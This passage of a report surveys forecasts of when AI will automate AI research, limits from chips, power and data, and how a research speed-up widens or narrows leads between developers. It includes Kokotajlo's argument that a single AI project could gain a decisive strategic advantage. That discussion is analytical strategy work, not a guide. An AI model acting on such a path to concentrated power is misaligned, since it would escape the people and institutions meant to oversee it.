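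If AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads puts the date in late 2027, and extending the trend in the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff puts it in mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

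The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the AI Futures Model. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, though even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large a chance of less than 4%. Keeping only those simulations makes sense if the model was sound and its settings were a little off. If the model was wrong, those simulations may match the November figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error and reached no strong conclusion.

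Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI research will be automated, but think AI will then lack data from other fields. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to superintelligence as one more milestone in AI research, and METR's report provides no evidence for or against that view.

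Tadepalli also doubts the large labour uplifts that people use to explain the doubled pace. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3. That understates the total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is still hard to reconcile with an uplift of 10 unless Anthropic gets far more from its models than OpenAI does.

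### Why the answers differ

| Model | What it assumes or holds fixed | Result | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Chips, budgets and software all grow | 50% chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under 3 years | Extra compute needed to cross that gap |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Human research time, shortened by AI | Automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Time people would need without AI |
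| Forethought, August 2025 | Fixed chips, no human delays | 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in one year, 20% of more than 10 | Initial speed-up and distance to the limits |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | No automation of chip-making or the wider economy | 26% chance of automated coding to superintelligence in under a year | Time-horizon trend (date), research judgement (speed) |
| Kwa for METR, February 2026 | No full automation, no superhuman judgement | 99% of AI research automated around 2032 | How fast ideas get harder and tasks get automated |
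| Cotra, November 2026 | Equal progress needed for each doubling of the pace | Superintelligence within a year | Whether the acceleration continues |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | The true size of the 2026 speed-up |

Part of the disagreement is only about definitions. An automated coder in 2028 and 99% automation of research in 2032 can both happen, because the last few research tasks may take years longer to automate than coding.

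The largest real difference between the models is in what happens when chips for experiments run short. In Kwa's model, more labour adds little at that point, so progress depends on a growing supply of compute. In the AI Futures Model, better judgement can replace much of that compute, and takeoff can last only months. Forethought's result is between the two because, in its model, labour can replace experiments at a diminishing rate and r falls as software approaches its limits.

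The forecasts from November 2026 differ from earlier ones mainly in where they start. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, his model gives a labour uplift of about 2.3 for that month, slightly below the 2.5 he later estimated from code output. An uplift of 10, which Cotra considers plausible, would mean AI could already do 90% of the work, a level Kwa's model doesn't reach until about the start of 2029. If the uplift is already 10, forecasts like Kwa's are more than two years behind.

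### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research, and less because of new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons had been growing faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

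The group also checked the original scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted, which would have moved the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In November, the group calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The 65% and 75% figures averaged many measures of progress, while the November figure covers only this effect, so AI could be behind the scenario overall but ahead on the measure that matters most for takeoff.

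Other forecasts were also too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, though accuracy on benchmarks and revenue is weak evidence of who can predict an intelligence explosion.

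Forecasts still vary widely. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, moved within months from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil sees a chance of around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

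The next measurements should narrow this range. Cotra's extrapolation puts AI progress at four times its old pace by May 2027. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, labour uplift would be about 3 by then, which on Redwood Research's assumptions makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR's index is imprecise, but it should be able to detect a difference that large.

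## Reasons to expect AI progress to slow or level off

People who expect a slowdown make three different claims. Some say chips, electricity, money or data will grow more slowly. Others say today's training methods can't teach certain skills, however much compute developers use. A third group expects AI to keep getting more capable but to change little outside the laboratory for decades. Only the first two claims are about AI progress itself, and evidence for one claim is often irrelevant to the others.

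### Chips, electricity, money and data

The compute behind the leading models can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The two companies could grow faster than the world total because they used only 15–20% of it at the end of that year. If they had 20% and both growth rates continued, their share would reach about 80% within five years. Their compute could then grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

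Keeping up fourfold growth from that point would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, even as chips get cheaper. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy. But it doesn't expect an abrupt halt, because even constant spending would enlarge the stock of chips for years.

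Bottlenecks already limit chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck in late 2024 was advanced packaging, which joins a chip's processors to its memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and in 2025 high-bandwidth memory became the main bottleneck. The three main suppliers of this memory have almost nothing left to sell, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The research firm Omdia also expects shortages until at least 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026).

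The most advanced processor factories may be the next bottleneck. AI chips took only about 11% of their output in 2024 and 2025, so AI chip designers could get more capacity by outbidding phone and computer makers. As AI's share rises, that option will run out and manufacturers will have to build new factories. Still, the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 while packaging and then memory were scarce, though the shortages probably kept growth below what buyers wanted.

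Larger orders for computing power also take longer to fill. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A very large data centre with its own power plant costs $10 billion to $30 billion and takes two to three years.

Plans for the largest data centres are an early test of this prediction. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for electric power at a single AI site had grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024. The largest site in November, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The largest that Epoch AI (2026) has found in plans for 2028 is a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with 2,263 megawatts. The record-setting sites planned for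 2028 have about half the power needed to stay on the earlier trend, and a line fitted to the planned sites rises 1.5-fold a year.

Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI found that the largest computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. If power grew only 1.5-fold a year and chips kept improving at the same rate, capacity would grow about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI calls the planned sites "at most weak evidence" of a slowdown because there are only five and construction dates often change. Developers could also train one model across several sites. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the leading system would need 9,000 megawatts by June 2030, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The Wisconsin site would have to quadruple in two years to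 match that projection.

Investors were still willing to fund this growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Suppliers made much of the lending possible by promising to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without such a promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

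The larger companies are less able to fund further expansion from their own earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders who expect AI revenue to keep rising. Money is unlikely to be the first limit, but it could suddenly become one if revenue falls short of what lenders expect.

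Training data may run short at about the same time. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Developers have partly replaced internet text with data generated by models, which works best where a computer can check the answers. Training runs may also stop getting longer around 2027. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, which would fall to about 3.6-fold if runs stopped getting longer.

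### If compute growth halved

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the rate of AI progress. At half the growth rate, a company's compute would double each year instead of quadrupling. In the model, AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can do) depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the time horizon grows eightfold in 13 months. With compute growth halved, the same increase would take 26 months.

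That model leaves out research labour, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. The calculations below instead use Redwood Research's assumptions that two-thirds of progress comes from research and that labour has an exponent of 0.55. In the long run, software progress is proportional to the growth of research input, as in the growth model described earlier. The middle row of the table is for the case where research labour, including AI labour, keeps growing as fast as compute did before the slowdown.

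| Effect on software progress | Overall pace, compared with before | Time to make a former year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 14 months |
| Falls to 78%, because experiments grow more slowly | 68% | 18 months |
| Halves | 50% | 24 months |

If compute stopped growing, the same three calculations would give 67%, 37% and zero. Halving its growth is much less drastic. Even in the bottom row, Anthropic would only slow from its doubled pace to the pace of 2024 and 2025, which was already fast.

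Limits on inputs are still a strong reason to expect slower progress, but they are mostly expected in 2027 or later. Most forecasts for the automation of AI research fall between 2027 and 2032, so chips could start to run short before or after AI does most of the research. Kwa's forecast, at the late end of that range, already allows for slower growth in compute.

### Skills that are hard to check

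Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. This works well for mathematics and code. Nobody has a program that can check whether a research question is worth asking or an idea is original, so progress in judging these things might level off while test scores keep rising. Automated research could then make AI faster and cheaper without improving the judgement that research depends on.

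Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, predicts in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that AI working on its own successors could greatly improve their speed and efficiency, which developers can measure. But he considers creativity the clearest example of a task whose results they can't measure. He also says that people can improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it, for example by sleeping on it, and that today's AI systems can't. He presents these ideas about creativity as hypotheses that need testing.

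The acceleration in AI progress in 2024 may not have been general, which gives some reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the acceleration in three measures that rely heavily on mathematics or programming, but not in a fourth, WeirdML, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not specially trained them for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in pace.

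*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that offers more direct evidence. Researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to abandon an approach. These are much the same decisions that people still make at Anthropic and OpenAI. The study tested agents at only one point in time, so it can't show whether these skills have stopped improving. Anthropic's comparison of its models' suggestions with its researchers' choices points to some improvement.

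Forecasting is a useful test because it takes judgement and the answers arrive only weeks or months later. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems in summer 2026 by 0.26 points per question, a margin easily explained by chance. The margin had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he had argued a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He changed his mind after they solved important open problems in mathematics.

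AI systems' success at forecasting weakens the claim that AI can do well only where a computer can check the answer immediately. But forecasting questions eventually have definite answers, and many research decisions don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says nobody yet knows how far this success extends to less standard questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. The mathematical results also leave open how well AI can do without checkable answers, since a computer can check a proof. They do show that training on checkable answers can produce new ideas.

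The limit may also differ by field. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test a change to an AI system, but advances in biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. If so, AI research could speed up while progress in other sciences lagged. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI could fully automate AI research without becoming generally superintelligent. AI's abilities would then be narrower, but the skills that AI research needs could still improve very fast.

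### Whether scores overstate ability

A high average score can hide unreliable work. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that is right 70% of the time. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over. If it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, someone has to check all its work. Most benchmarks don't distinguish between these cases. His team measured consistency, resistance to small changes, awareness of errors and the seriousness of failures in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

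A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks half the time, but only tasks of about one hour 80% of the time. Even 80% is too low for work that nobody checks. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

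These are good reasons to doubt how much of a researcher's job AI can do today, but scores can be exaggerated without their growth slowing. In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), halving every measured time horizon delayed the projected arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by only 0.6 years, while doubling the horizon's doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years. Stricter measures have also kept rising. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd found that it did so in April.

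### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", but they think it could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They expect this to happen in four stages: developers improve AI's capabilities, companies build products from them, the first users adopt these products, and finally organisations, laws and jobs change to make full use of them. The last stage takes decades.

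Their main example is the electric factory. Owners first replaced a central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. They gained much more once they had rearranged factories around small motors and assembly lines, and hiring, training and laws had changed to match, which took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks software companies have barely begun the equivalent change. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. AI has done much less to shorten the other two-thirds, which consists of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what goes out to customers.

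The essay's argument allows AI capabilities to improve quickly, so it doesn't predict slower AI progress. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan says the framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks with past patterns. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI, superintelligence or an economic transformation. A company could use "recursive self-improvement" to describe a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, or a system that replaces the creativity of the entire AI research community.

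He also thinks many limits lie outside the laboratory. A cancer drug designed by an AI system still has to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. No system can predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too quickly, and he believes a surprising number of other tasks have similar limits.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Todd finds no large effects on economic output or employment so far, which is consistent with the essay. But adoption has been fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The framework is also a poor guide to AI research. An AI company uses the systems it makes, so it can reorganise its own work without waiting for customers, and Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work. Google's result is closer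 to Narayanan's account, since its AI wrote most of the code without speeding up progress.

Slow adoption of AI could still slow AI research. If customers take decades to reorganise around AI, revenue might grow too slowly to justify spending trillions of dollars on data centres, which would limit the supply of compute.

### Earlier predictions of a plateau

Limits on one training method slow AI progress as a whole only if developers fail to find another. In 2024, many people said that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was reaching its limits, but Todd notes that Epoch AI's index began to rise faster that year. Those people may have been partly right about pretraining. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models, so a new method could have more than made up for weaker returns from pretraining.

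METR also warned in its 2025 paper on time horizons that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, after which growth would slow, though it thought faster growth more likely. The faster trend has continued, and Todd says a major reason his early forecasts were too low is that he expected a partial return to the slower one.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted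 results like these in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Scores on hard tests also rose sooner than expected. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were closer. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated scores on a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

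This record is strong evidence against confident claims that current methods cannot do a particular task. It is much weaker evidence against a slowdown in chips and electricity, because it is too early to check most predictions of one. They are for 2027 or later and depend on factories and power plants that take years to build.

### What a slowdown would look like

A few months without higher benchmark scores would be weak evidence of a slowdown. The top score on a benchmark can stop rising because models already answer nearly every question, or because companies keep their best models private. Epoch AI deals with some of these problems by fitting several curves to older results, including a straight line and lines that bend, and checking which best predicts the next six months of results. It then repeats the test with individual results left out, to see whether the answer depends on one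 unusual model. Researchers could use the same method to look for a slowdown by adding curves that flatten.

Only a large slowdown would show up quickly. At Anthropic's recent pace, the best score on its index rises about 13 or 14 points in six months. If progress halved, the gain would be about 7 points, and the difference should be detectable within a year. If compute growth halved but software progress stayed the same, the gain would be about 11 points, and the shortfall would probably be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty. METR's analyses of a whole year at Anthropic gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

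Comparing several measures would help to identify the cause:

- If compute were running short, scores would rise more slowly in most fields at once, and the price of renting chips would probably go up. Todd reports that this price rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Strong demand has the same effect, so the price means little unless progress also slows.
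- If methods were reaching a ceiling, scores in mathematics and code would keep rising while results on forecasting, unfamiliar tasks and open-ended research levelled off. Repeating the study of unpublished research questions with each new generation of models would test this directly.
- If AI were becoming more capable without much effect outside the laboratory, test scores would keep rising while revenue and paid use grew more slowly.

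A shortage of compute would probably be visible first. Satellite images and building permits reveal large data centres long before they open, so the sites due in 2028 should show during 2027 whether growth in power is slowing.

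## How faster progress changes the gap between leader and followers

A speed-up in AI research can widen a developer's lead or almost erase it, depending on how soon its rivals speed up too. Suppose two developers each triple their software's efficiency every year, and one is six months ahead. The leader's software is then √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient as the follower's. If automated research makes the leader's progress ten times faster, its software will be 3^5 = 243 times as efficient as before after six months.

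If the follower has to work everything out for itself and speeds up six months later, the leader will by then be 243 times ahead, although its lead in time will still be six months. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because the methods are public, the leader stays 1.7 times ahead. The follower can then reach the leader's present level in about 18 days, a tenth of the six months it would otherwise take.

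Six months after the leader speeds up (follower's software at the start = 1):

| Case | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Follower speeds up six months later | 421 | 1.7 | 243 | 6 months |
| Follower gets half the speed-up at once | 421 | 16 | 27 | 7 months |
| Both speed up at once | 421 | 243 | 1.7 | 18 days |

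At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a follower that stayed six months behind would trail by a factor of 3 instead of 1.7. Whether followers share the speed-up therefore makes a modest difference today, but it would make a far larger one at the speeds in the takeoff forecasts. The example also depends on the new pace lasting. If diminishing returns slow the leader (r below 1), the follower has a chance to catch up.

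### A decisive lead from a gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance that one AI project or system could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even in a gradual takeoff. For the sake of argument, he accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. People who expected a gradual takeoff had often argued that no single project could get far ahead, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined while its rivals copied it or joined forces against it.

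He believed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a 3-year lead should be enough at 10 times that pace, and a 0.3-year lead at 100 times.

In a simple model, a project can build up such a lead without out-innovating everyone else. Each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries for all projects to use or hoard them for itself. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most discoveries to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more.

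Hoarding research preserves a lead only if rivals can't get hold of it through leaks or spying. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people in ordinary companies and governments would still be doing the leaking and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also thought the leading AI companies could "go quiet" for years and rely on funding from investors or governments. Rivals might form a coalition to share their research, but he considered that harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face.

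His own scenario supports the argument less than he thought. Spying, leaks and sales in that scenario cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But six months at 10 to 100 times the Industrial Revolution's pace equals only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

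Critics also attacked the historical analogies. Kokotajlo thought that the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, could have defeated the rest of the world. One critic replied that its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry and trade of 1910 could not have supplied them. The critic also cited Afghanistan, where the American invasion of 2001 ended in political defeat even though most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989. Kokotajlo thought that Germany could have seized what it needed in time, but he accepted the point about Afghanistan. A lead in technology is evidently worth less to a state that lacks supplies or pursues aims that better weapons can't achieve.

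He later found that he had made a more basic mistake, confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the projects are like identical cars speeding up on the same road. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If most ideas are public, they push every project forward, and the lead in time shrinks.

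Suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead. Progress then becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own, while the follower gains the same 900 plus 90 of its own. After a year, the lead has grown from 100 ideas to 110, but the follower can now gain 110 ideas in about six weeks.

Kokotajlo concluded that if most ideas are public, keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He was unsure which kind of lead matters. The leader in the example became slightly stronger if power depends on how many ideas a rival lacks, but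 lost almost all of its advantage if power depends on how long a rival needs to respond.

### How a speed-up reaches rivals

Published research reaches every developer at once, so it tends to speed up leaders and followers together. The leading companies now withhold much of what would help a rival most, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Even so, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 suggests in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that catching up may be easier than leading, because the leaders' products show everyone else which direction works.

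A company can delay even that clue by using a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before the launch of Claude Fable 5, a public model with about the same score. For those 15 weeks, Anthropic could use a model of that quality in its own research while most outsiders couldn't use it or learn from its answers. If software improves threefold a year, it improves by a factor of 1.4 during a 15-week delay. At ten times that pace, it would improve by a factor of 24.

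Other delays are much shorter. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later. Companies also have a strong financial reason to release models. In 2019, Kokotajlo could point to DeepMind as an exception, because it had never made a profit and survived on its parent company's money. Anthropic's bills for chips and infrastructure are almost $10 billion a quarter, so it would find it hard to stop releasing models unless a government funded it.

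Employees who move to a rival take their expertise with them. Britain tried to stop this during the Industrial Revolution, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and skills out of the country anyway. Kokotajlo argues that it is much easier to prevent leaks from a single AI company than from a whole economy. Automation could make it easier still, because an employee can't memorise what thousands of AI agents learned from their experiments. What they do remember would also go out of date sooner. If progress were ten times faster, a researcher's knowledge would become as outdated in three months between jobs as it would in 30 months at today's pace.

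A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gets the finished system without needing to understand how the developer made it. A successful theft could wipe out a lead overnight, but the thief would still need chips to run the model and keep improving it.

### Each side's share of compute

Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model but has only a fifth of the chips. It can run a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments, so in the Cobb-Douglas formula it does a fifth as much research. If the leader progresses ten times as fast as before and the follower twice as fast, then in six months the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace and the follower makes one. At a threefold gain per year, the leader ends up 3^4 = 81 times ahead, even though they started level. Without the speed-up, the same difference in chips would produce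 a gap of only about 1.6 times. The calculation leaves out anything the follower copies after the theft, but it shows why a shortage of chips matters more when AI does the research.

So far, developers with much less compute have kept up surprisingly well. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, open models, whose weights anyone can download, have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Open models have done this with far smaller budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scored only two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about an eleventh of the training compute.

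Efficiency gains at the 6.3-fold annual rate used earlier would explain only a 2.4-fold saving over that period. The rest, a factor of nearly five, could come from copying, tuning the model to the tests, or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a model. Moonshot unveiled a later model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, which helps Moonshot win users but doesn't give it more chips for experiments.

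Cheaper models partly offset a follower's disadvantage. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that one attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that got equally far. If these prices reflect the chips used, a follower could run almost twice as many copies on the same hardware. But prices also include profit margins, so the true advantage may be smaller.

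### The gaps in late 2026

Most measurements of a lead count the time since the leader had the follower's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a public closed model first matched each open model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since the best open models are Chinese, the gap between open and closed models is also roughly the gap between China and the United States.

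Estimates of how far followers trail the leader vary by months depending on the tests used. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a US government study, put the Chinese model about eight months behind, but it looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public mathematics test, but lost by 44% to 60% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Followers may tune their models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into their training data.

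The measured gap between leader and followers also depends on how an index combines its tests. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 put it about 1.5 months behind on the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of the first index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, while the second accounts for how hard each test is. Followers also look level with the leaders on any fixed set of tests once the leaders' scores are near the maximum. On a set that SemiAnalysis used for an earlier generation, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had by then moved on to reasoning models.

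Gaps in hacking ability tend to be larger. In a joint British and American government test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026, as reported in Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). AISI found that open models trailed by less on short tests of single skills than on long attacks against simulated networks, though it had fewer of the long tests. The gap was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and had narrowed by mid-2026. Three months later, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a gap near the top of AISI's range, after American models had made large gains in hacking.

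| Who is behind | Measured by | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis progress index | 3 |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis progress index | 6 |
| Best open model, October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Best open models, mid-2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Open models, average for early 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
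| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | NIST | Five fields, some tests unpublished | 8 |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 |

Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April 2026 (reported in Caixin Global, 2026), but even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index with 169 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 166. At the rate of progress Epoch AI found, 14 points a year, a three-point gap equals two or three months of progress. At twice that rate, it equals about half as much time.

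The same scores show roughly which companies have shared in the recent speed-up. In November 2025, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored about 150, and Google's scored 153. Anthropic and OpenAI each gained about 19 points in the next ten months, or 23 a year. Google gained 13 in eleven months, or 14 a year. That matches the pace before the speed-up and is consistent with Google's own report of a steady trend.

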